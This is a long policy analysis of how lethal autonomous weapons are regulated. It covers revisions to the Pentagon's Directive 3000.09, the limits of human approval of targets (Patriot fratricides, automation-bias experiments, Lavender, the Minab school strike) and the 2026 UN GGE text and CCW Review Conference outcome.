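The old defensive exemption required people to be present where the weapon was, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that safeguard, so the Navy could put a supervised anti-aircraft system on an uncrewed ship without senior approval. On bases and crewed ships, the exemption still covers only weapons for local defence against sudden or massed attacks, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles has no such condition. Scharre calls the omission interesting. It could matter a great deal if a supervised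 weapon on an uncrewed boat could engage aircraft far away.

Other differences are smaller than they look. The 2012 text excluded "selecting humans as targets" from the defensive exemption, and the 2023 phrase "materiel targets" has the same effect. An excerpt from the 2012 directive published by Lawfare, a law and security website, also required designers to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle would not start choosing new targets by itself if it lost communications. The 2023 text drops this rule, but a weapon designed to choose new targets in that situation would now have an autonomous mode and so would need senior review.

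On balance, the revision made it easier to put supervised defences in new places and harder to give an approved attack weapon new targets without anyone noticing. It also loosened control more broadly by softening the testing standard for every weapon under the directive and by letting a single official request a waiver of the senior review, which previously required three officials to agree.

### The 2026 rewrite

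President Trump ordered the next revision on 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required a review every year after that. The memorandum doesn't list the clauses to change, but the update must be consistent with a general policy. Under that policy, national security agencies must speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but they must also test AI systems rigorously and make sure that people can control them. An official could cite the memorandum either to shorten the senior review or to defend it.

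As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued the update or admitted missing the deadline. The revision may be late, or finished but unpublished. Nobody outside the government can yet say what it changes, and the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The defence committees may know more, because a law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to notify them of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons.

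Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, objected to the order a week later in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes might increase the risks to US troops. Weaker reviews could lead to attacks on friendly forces or on civilians in countries that host US bases. Those countries might then restrict American bases or overflights, which would give an enemy a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an attack. Gallego asked six questions, including whether the Pentagon had assessed this threat and whether its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. He asked for answers by 26 June but had received none when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter.

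Gallego argued for careful permission rather than a ban, and he was warning against an update that "significantly reduces safeguards", though nobody had yet seen the update. Horowitz was less worried, and told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, since commanders have their own reasons to avoid weapons that fail. Commanders do have that incentive, but it is stronger for failures that endanger their own troops than for failures that kill strangers, and it is weaker when political leaders demand speed. In January Hegseth had already told the department to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

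### Putting the limits into law

The Pentagon can rewrite its own directive without a vote in Congress. Several 2026 bills would change that. The most important is the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June. Arms Control Today reports that the draft would write the existing review process into law and define more precisely what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and the Pentagon would have to keep a register of failures and near misses.

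Much of the text came from two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. The draft still favours autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would require the Pentagon's office for operational testing to make sure that weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, which could leave it with too few testers to do so.

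The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon but covers more software. It would direct the department to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" and noted that the US military had used such systems extensively to plan strikes in the war in Iran. The directive currently requires two approvals for a drone that selects a radar target by itself, but none for a decision-support system that recommends a hundred targets and isn't part of a weapon.

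Individual senators also introduced bills, including Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026). Even the Senate committee's text would leave the Pentagon some discretion. It keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", so officials would still decide what is appropriate for each weapon, within the new requirements for supervision and manual control.

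### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. It would be the military's 12th combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026). Combatant commands direct operations in a region or a field of warfare, such as cyberspace. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will also set up a component of the new command.

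The planning team's memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's first operational capability, and the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, notes that Congress must authorise a new combatant command. The Senate committee's draft would require a similar command. If Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

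The command would also have "service-like authorities", including some power to buy equipment, which Directive 3000.09 isn't written to cover. The directive makes the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing and testing autonomous weapons and submitting them for approval. Most combatant commanders have duties only when they use the weapons. If the new command starts to develop or buy drones, the Pentagon will need to say clearly that the command must submit them for review too. The 2026 update would be the obvious place to do so.

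The command's mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces quickly, so its staff will want fast approvals. Hegseth has already put similar pressure on officials who handle weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November under which these officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a joint task force. That may be sensible for a base with hostile drones overhead, and many of these weapons would be exempt from the senior review anyway. If the Pentagon treated autonomous attack weapons the same way, officials would have to justify refusing a weapon, but might not be questioned about approving a poorly tested one until it failed.

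### What the procedure catches and what outsiders can check

The directive works well when designers deliberately increase a weapon's autonomy. An engineer who wants to add a new kind of target has to explain the change to three officials with different responsibilities before the department has spent most of the money. The directive also requires designers to set limits on time and area, which the laws of war require only indirectly. It is weaker when someone inside the programme has to recognise that the rules apply, as with a drone labelled semi-autonomous or an experiment that gradually becomes an operation.

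All the reviewers work for the defence secretary. The deputy secretary can waive the review, and holders of that office signed both the 2012 and 2023 directives. A determined secretary could rewrite the conditions, replace civilian reviewers who objected, or have a deputy waive the process. At present, the secretary would only have to tell Congress about a rewrite or a waiver, and only afterwards. The reviews are not necessarily a formality, though, and officials may well have turned weapons down.

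Outsiders can read the rules but can't see how officials apply them. In 2019, the Congressional Research Service reported that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review (Human Rights Watch, 2023). When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. A spokesperson gave the same answer in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), and DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about the reviews. The Pentagon may therefore have approved several weapons in secret, rejected them all, or judged every candidate exempt.

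Until the end of 2029, the defence secretary must send Congress's defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Since the 2026 defence act, these reports must also cover legal reviews. Committee members could use them to find out whether the reviewers ever reject a weapon. Foreign governments receive no such reports, so they have to trust American diplomats who cite the directive as proof of responsible conduct.

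## Human approval as a safeguard, and how it performs

Most rules that conditionally allow lethal AI systems rely on a person who approves each attack, or who watches and can stop it. That person is meant to prevent software errors from causing wrongful deaths, but can do so only if they notice the error in time and are free to act on it.

### What an approver needs

An approver needs time to examine each proposed target. They also need some information that doesn't come from the machine, because someone who rechecks the same faulty record will usually reach the same conclusion. Commanders must accept refusals without punishing the people who make them, and the workload must leave time for refusals, which usually take longer than approvals.

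Suppose a reviewer works a ten-hour shift and takes 4 minutes to approve a target but 24 minutes to refuse one, because a refusal means looking for other evidence and writing an explanation. With 100 targets to review, the reviewer has time to refuse ten. With 140 there is time to refuse two, and with 150 there is time to refuse none. A 50% increase in targets has removed the safeguard, although a person still approves every strike.

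The average time per target is the reviewers' total working time divided by the number of targets. The figures below assume ten-hour shifts.

| Targets proposed per shift | Time per target with one reviewer | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 hour | 1 |
| 100 | 6 minutes | 5 |
| 1,000 | 36 seconds | 50 |

The bottom row is realistic. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their war with Iran in February 2026. Fifty reviewers is not many for a large military, and planners had probably examined many of the targets before the war, so the pace alone doesn't prove that anyone rushed. But armies buy targeting software partly to save staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using the Maven Smart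 System matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If both groups handled the same number of targets, the staff hours spent on each one fell by about 99%. Some of those hours were surely clerical, but others were probably spent checking targets.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

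The first aircraft lost was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display wrongly showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado's equipment was faulty and did not reply. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

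The British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. They also had little independent information, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

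In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootings, describes how commanders then added a human step. They put the launchers on standby, so that a battery in automatic mode could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Soon afterwards, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar. An officer at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The first available launcher fired at once and, with no ballistic missile to hit, its missile homed in on a US Navy F-18. The officer had made the decision to fire without realising it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to abort the missile in flight, which Hawley considers unwarranted.

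*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights, which works out to about one such shooting for every 20,000 flights. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so a system that misidentified very few aircraft could still be wrong in a large share of its launches. A crew could also work for weeks without seeing a mistake, and so learn to trust the display.

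The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success but recommended more operator control. Hawley doubts that supervision can be made reliable, because people are bad at staying alert while nothing happens. One general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". For about 20 years, the military had required "positive human control" over such systems without clearly defining it. In Hawley's experience, officials treated the requirement as met if a "warm body" was at the console.

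### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Michael Horowitz, who later presented the 2023 directive for the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to advice when identifying aircraft. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they next received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random.

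In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report that participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They estimate that the rate for AI advice was 20% among people who knew least about AI, peaked at 25% among those with a moderate background and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more deferential than none. But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. Participants had got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, and someone that unsure may be wise to take advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who relies on AI than of how often AI misleads them.

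In May 2025, Kahn and Horowitz, with Laura Resnick Samotin, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%.

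Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The 45% is probably too high. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their count of 1,592 civilian rounds is close to the expected total for all the easier rounds with AI advice. That total is about 1,560, given 702 people, five easier rounds each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct first answer and the participant kept it.

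Neither experiment reproduced the pressure of war, and in both, participants answered before they saw the advice. A reviewer who sees the machine's recommendation first may find it harder to form a separate view, so the experiments could understate the problem. But professionals may do better than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of research on AI explanations, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Studies of experts doing realistic work found much weaker bias or none. An officer clearing a long list under time pressure has an expert's training but incentives somewhat like those of the online workers.

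### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system is the best-known case of approval that may have been nominal. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine, relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They described a decision-support system that gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants, and marked people with high scores as potential targets. The list reached as many as 37,000 people at one point, according to the summary in Fortune (2024), which could not verify the sources' claims.

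The sources said the army knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. Early in the war, it did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind a name, and one source spent about "20 seconds" on each, mostly to confirm that the target was male, according to the investigation quoted in Longreads (2024). Sources also said the army allowed strikes on a single junior militant that were expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians, and sometimes allowed strikes on a senior commander that were expected to kill more than 100.

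If the error rate held across the whole list of 37,000 names, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking a target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could clear the list in about 206 hours. At half an hour each, that would take 18,500 hours, or roughly nine years of full-time work.

The army disputes this account, saying that the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the army did not deny Lavender's existence in its statement. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, think the claim that officers had only seconds to decide was probably incorrect. They attribute the army's use of Lavender to the level of confidence commanders would accept. If so, the main human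 decision was to set a threshold for the whole list, and the officers who approved individual strikes mostly applied it. Under either account, the army could truthfully say that people decided, so its assurance is little evidence of how they did so.

### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Former officials told O'Connor that the military's AI targeting software had largely worked as programmed, but the people using it may have been unable to keep up.

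On the first day, 28 February, missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault, probably because of an intelligence error, according to a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The military believed the site was a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and its records of the site were out of date.

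AI's role is much less clear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but the Pentagon had still not published its full inquiry in late October, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) describes the question as unresolved. Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026) makes a stronger claim in its headline than in its text, which summarises Bloomberg's reporting and lists overreliance on AI as one cause alongside old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staffing cuts. Sources quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people instead.

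The dispute has limited bearing on human approval. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance at the school, but Semafor explains that reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. More time with the same file might not have helped them. They needed either a public map or a recent image to compare with an old one, and it isn't known whether anyone asked for such a comparison.

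US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). The AI checks could work well if the software searches sources the original analysts did not use. If it searches the same database, it will repeat the error and make it seem more credible.

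### People err too, and approval can improve

Humans also make targeting mistakes. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress. Human analysts correctly identified 84% of objects in Pentagon data published in 2024, according to Air Force Times. Maven correctly identified about 60%, and less than 30% in bad conditions, though those figures are too old to describe today's software. Human approval is also not always practical. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a Patriot crew facing a large salvo of ballistic missiles needs a high level of automation.

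Training appears to help. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference. A good approver should behave roughly this way, although the study can't show that West Point's teaching was the reason. After the 2003 shootings, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught Patriot operators to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that the training was still too short and that operators moved on before they became proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events didn't follow the script.

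Interface design may be easier to change. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the best designs make users verify the machine's output independently. An army could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, as the experiments did, and show the date of every image and record. However, earlier studies found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

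Auditors could test human review by adding known false targets to the queue during exercises and counting how many the reviewers reject. A low refusal rate alone is ambiguous, since it may mean that the target list is good or that nobody is reading it. Auditors could also increase the number of proposals until performance dropped, which would give commanders an evidence-based limit on workload.

### Whether "a human decides" can be a bright line

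If a rule requires only that a person authorise each individual target, an inspector could check compliance in the logs. The rule would forbid the radar-hunting drone, whose commander never chooses a particular radar. But it would allow Lavender, even if everything Abraham's sources said is true, and forbid a Patriot crew from using automatic mode against incoming missiles. The order that destroyed the F-18 might even count as an authorisation, unless the rule also required people to know that they were authorising an attack.

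A rule that the person must exercise real judgment avoids those results, but judgment is a matter of degree. Time, independent information and freedom to refuse can all shrink gradually, and no particular number of seconds separates a decision from a rubber stamp. Diplomats in the treaty talks use the phrase "human judgement and control", which also does not specify how much judgment is enough.

Drafters could still set minimum standards for human approval, such as requiring a recent image from a source the software did not use, or limiting how many targets each reviewer handles per shift. The exact figures would be somewhat arbitrary, as speed limits are, but inspectors could enforce them. Directive 3000.09 contains no such figures.

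## The United Nations text that combines bans with conditions

The GGE spent 30 days of formal meetings between 2024 and 2026 on a text that takes the two-tier approach. The group's mandate was to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether that instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a first version from states' proposals in 2024 and kept revising it. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the later versions, including a "rolling text" of 18 December 2025, a draft report of 7 July 2026, a revised draft of 3 September, and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which the group adopted on 4 September.

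### The prohibitions

The December draft of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) contained four prohibitions. The table compares each with the law that already applied.

| Prohibition in the December 2025 draft | Existing law | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons that by nature cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot be used lawfully | IHL already forbids their use | Nothing |
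| Using a weapon if its effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as IHL requires | IHL already forbids attacks whose effects cannot be limited | At most, the word "anticipated" |
| Attacking civilians or civilian objects | The rule of distinction | Nothing |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | States must review new weapons, but IHL has no general ban on owning unlawful ones | A limit on production and possession |

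The rule on effects is the most useful of the three that cover use. A weapons reviewer can learn from it that unpredictability alone can make an attack unlawful, even if the weapon happens to hit the right target. The ICRC regards the rule as a way of putting the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice, and urged states to keep it. But someone has to judge each case, because the test is what IHL requires "in the circumstances of their use".

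Only the paragraph on production and possession went clearly beyond existing law, and the chair deleted it the day before the group adopted its report. It said that states "shall refrain" from making or transferring the forbidden weapons but could keep a minimum number for training and developing countermeasures. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the meeting on 3 September, records the chair's explanation that some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken states' existing obligations. The chair suggested that a future negotiation could return to the subject. Austria, Belgium and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk that buyers would divert such weapons to others.

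The remaining prohibitions exclude little. They forbid the heat-seeking version of the radar drone, which chases the radar's crew, only if it cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians or if its user cannot predict and limit what it will do. An army with good test results and a remote battlefield could argue that neither was the case. In August, the ICRC had asked the group to add a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Neither proposal appears in the chair's account of the revised draft or in his later summary of the adopted text.

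### Human judgement and control

The conditions are more ambitious than the bans. According to the December draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to make sure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. The draft lists measures that states should take:

- keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
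- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, including through machine learning during use
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects"

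IHL doesn't explicitly require an off switch or a cap on the number of attacks, so these measures would add to the law. However, the draft introduces them with "should", so most of what it adds is advice. Its prohibitions are worded as firm rules but mostly repeat existing law. The measures also contain no figures. A commander who limited a swarm to 1,000 attacks over a month would have set a limit on number and duration, but the effects might still be too unpredictable to be lawful.

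The December draft's restriction to military objects was gone by July. In the ICRC's reading, it would have kept autonomous weapons away from objects that are military only temporarily. It might also have discouraged weapons that target people, since a soldier is a lawful target but isn't an object. Although the restriction was only advice, it was the closest the draft came to the ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

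The paragraphs on control were among the most disputed, and the chair scheduled an informal meeting outside the broadcast sessions on the evening of 3 September to settle them. Panama had called human control the heart of the discussion. Türkiye stated that the references to "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control at every phase, according to a United Nations transcript. The chair used the same word order when he presented the adopted report. The December phrase was "human judgement and control", in which "human" naturally describes both words. In the new order, "human" may describe only "judgment", so one could argue that software could exercise some of the control.

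### Testing, life-cycle duties and accountability

Under the December draft, states should review the legality of a weapon before deploying it and again after any change that significantly affects how it picks targets. They should test it in realistic simulations, train its operators and commanders, and reduce both bias in its data and automation bias in its users "as much as possible". The duty to reduce automation bias is hard to enforce. An army could meet it with a training video, because the draft sets no minimum time per target and no limit on a reviewer's workload.

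One condition became stricter during 2026. The July draft required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December draft had not used those terms. The explainability requirement could be a serious obstacle for drones that recognise their targets with neural networks. Some delegations objected that the four concepts had no agreed meaning in IHL. The chair kept the paragraph in the September draft because many others considered it essential, and added an explanation of what the concepts required.

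Under the December draft, people remain responsible for their decisions because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure individual accountability, suppress violations and have an effective way to investigate incidents. Each state would investigate its own forces, with no inspectors and no duty to report incidents to other governments. The draft encourages but does not require states to share their methods of legal review.

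The chair's explanations on 3 September and the ICRC's paper on the July draft show the main changes after December:

| Subject | December 2025 | Change by 3 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Production, stockpiling and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapons cannot be used lawfully | Deleted |
| Military objects | States should restrict use to them | Deleted |
| Reach of IHL | Applies "regardless of the technology used" | Reference to technology deleted |
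| Knowledge of the weapon's limits and effects | States should ensure that users understand them | States ensure that they *can* be understood |
| National duties on accountability | States "must" prevent violations and investigate incidents | Reworded to allow for different national obligations, and shortened |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Not mentioned in those terms | Added |

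Changing "understood" to "can be understood" weakens the requirement. An army could satisfy the new wording by issuing a clear manual, even if the commander never reads it. The chair made the change because understanding is difficult to guarantee, which is true, but a state could at least test its commanders' understanding.

Austria complained a week later that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, but it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly called the text sufficient to start negotiations, although it did not reflect all the progress the group had made.

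### What governments want

Russia argues that IHL already applies fully to these weapons and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a September preparatory meeting, also records Russia's claim that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce harm. Russia accepts that humans must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. This position is compatible with the adopted prohibitions because they repeat existing law, and a government that considers that law sufficient loses little by repeating it.

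The United States also accepts the two-tier structure. On 3 September its delegate said that the draft dealt well with the need to identify prohibitions and develop a regulatory framework. The United States wanted the text to state existing law correctly and to make clear where it went beyond that law. This concern is reasonable, because the United States has not joined all the treaties that other delegations rely on, but addressing it tends to turn new duties into recommendations. Jurist reported that the United States favoured voluntary norms at the November conference.

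China welcomed the September report and asked for a follow-up mandate that everyone could accept, but said little about what the mandate should contain. China's main contribution is a distinction between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons, set out in a 2022 working paper. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing that an army would want to buy, and China could support it without giving up any weapon it is likely to build. A timer would be enough to exempt the radar drone from the ban, although without a radio link the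 drone might not count as acceptable either.

Britain called the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons "uniquely suited" to work on these weapons and said it grounds the discussions in international humanitarian law. Britain wanted a new mandate with broad support and a process that keeps drawing on legal, military and technical expertise. It did not call for a treaty in its September statements.

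France and Germany are closer to the supporters of a treaty. In 2022, they and five other European states proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. Both also joined the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), which Brazil delivered for 39 parties that were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the chair's text. But a year later, France reminded the group that it had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and said France could live with the September draft as it stood.

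Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol to the CCW. They argue that governments wrote the laws of war for human decisions, so applying them to machines leaves too much to interpretation. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches" that could undermine the law. This only partly answers Russia's argument. The supporters are right that a commander can't determine from a rule as general as proportionality how long a drone may search, but the adopted text doesn't specify this either. Making the same text binding would make the duties firmer but not much more precise.

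### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. The seven states and their supporters wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Russia had said in September that the GGE should remain a forum for discussion, and Austria had answered that another mandate to deliberate would resolve nothing.

The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report, says that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Negotiators argued over a few words through the last night and finished after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, a day late. They gave the GGE two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. The GGE will then recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

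The new mandate requires the group to draft an instrument, whereas the old one required only elements of one. But the main dispute is unresolved, and any party can block the choice of a binding protocol in 2028, as it could in 2026. One diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse". The conference's Swiss president said the outcome showed that diplomacy could still deliver concrete results, while the ICRC regretted the failure to agree on an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

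Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A government that is open to negotiations may still reject the treaty they produce. The figure also doesn't necessarily show that support grew after August, because Stop Killer Robots (2026) was then counting only states that were ready to negotiate from the GGE's text. It counted over 70, including 66 CCW parties. Still, if nearly all of the 98 are CCW parties, they make up about three-quarters of its members and would probably have won in a body that decided by vote.

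### Why consensus favours conditions

A single objection is enough to stop a decision under the CCW, so a proposal with overwhelming support can still fail. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99% chance of accepting a clause, the chance that all of them would accept it would be about 28% (0.99^128). The true figure would differ because governments influence one another.

The need for consensus weakens bans more than conditions. Any state that owns a weapon or plans to build it has an obvious reason to object to a ban on that class of weapon. Negotiators can usually save a condition by adding a flexible word. "Context-appropriate" control can mean an operator approving each target in one army and a commander setting a search area in another, and both governments can sign. The bans most likely to survive are those that repeat existing law or describe weapons that nobody wants. The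 GGE's text fits this pattern closely, although its stricter testing requirements show that not every change made under consensus is a concession to the most reluctant states.

In 1995 the CCW's members agreed to ban blinding laser weapons, so requiring consensus doesn't make bans impossible, at least when few armies depend on the weapon. Many armies already used anti-personnel mines, however, and in 1996 the members tightened the conditions on mines but could not agree to prohibit them. A group of willing states then negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW and finished it the following year.

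The rule also gives a reluctant government influence over procedure. When the GGE opened its last session on 31 August, Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that non-governmental participants would not "politicise" the work or accuse states of wrongdoing. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia said that if they did, its agreement would lapse and the group would have to reconsider the question. This was a serious threat because the group had about 30 hours of meeting time left.

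A state does not need the veto to avoid new legal obligations, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. The United States or Russia could let others adopt a binding protocol and stay out. By blocking the protocol, they avoid political pressure to join and prevent a standard that other governments could use to criticise them. Consensus also helps supporters of regulation, because it keeps the leading military powers involved in the drafting. Russia and the United States both let the September text through, so campaigners can quote it to both governments.

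### A treaty outside the CCW

Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be prepared to consider another process. Willing governments could organise one themselves, as they did for mines, or ask the UN General Assembly to convene negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The Assembly decides by vote, and in December 2024 it adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against. When the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the subject in late 2025, 156 states were in favour and five against, including Russia, the United States and Israel. Such resolutions don't bind anyone, and a vote to hold consultations is much easier to win than a vote for a treaty. But these results show that opponents could not easily stop the Assembly from starting negotiations.

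A treaty made this way could restore provisions lost in the GGE, and no single government could remove a clause on the last evening of negotiations. It could ban states from making, storing or selling prohibited weapons, and ban weapons that target people. It could also cover police and border guards, whereas the CCW deals only with armed conflict.

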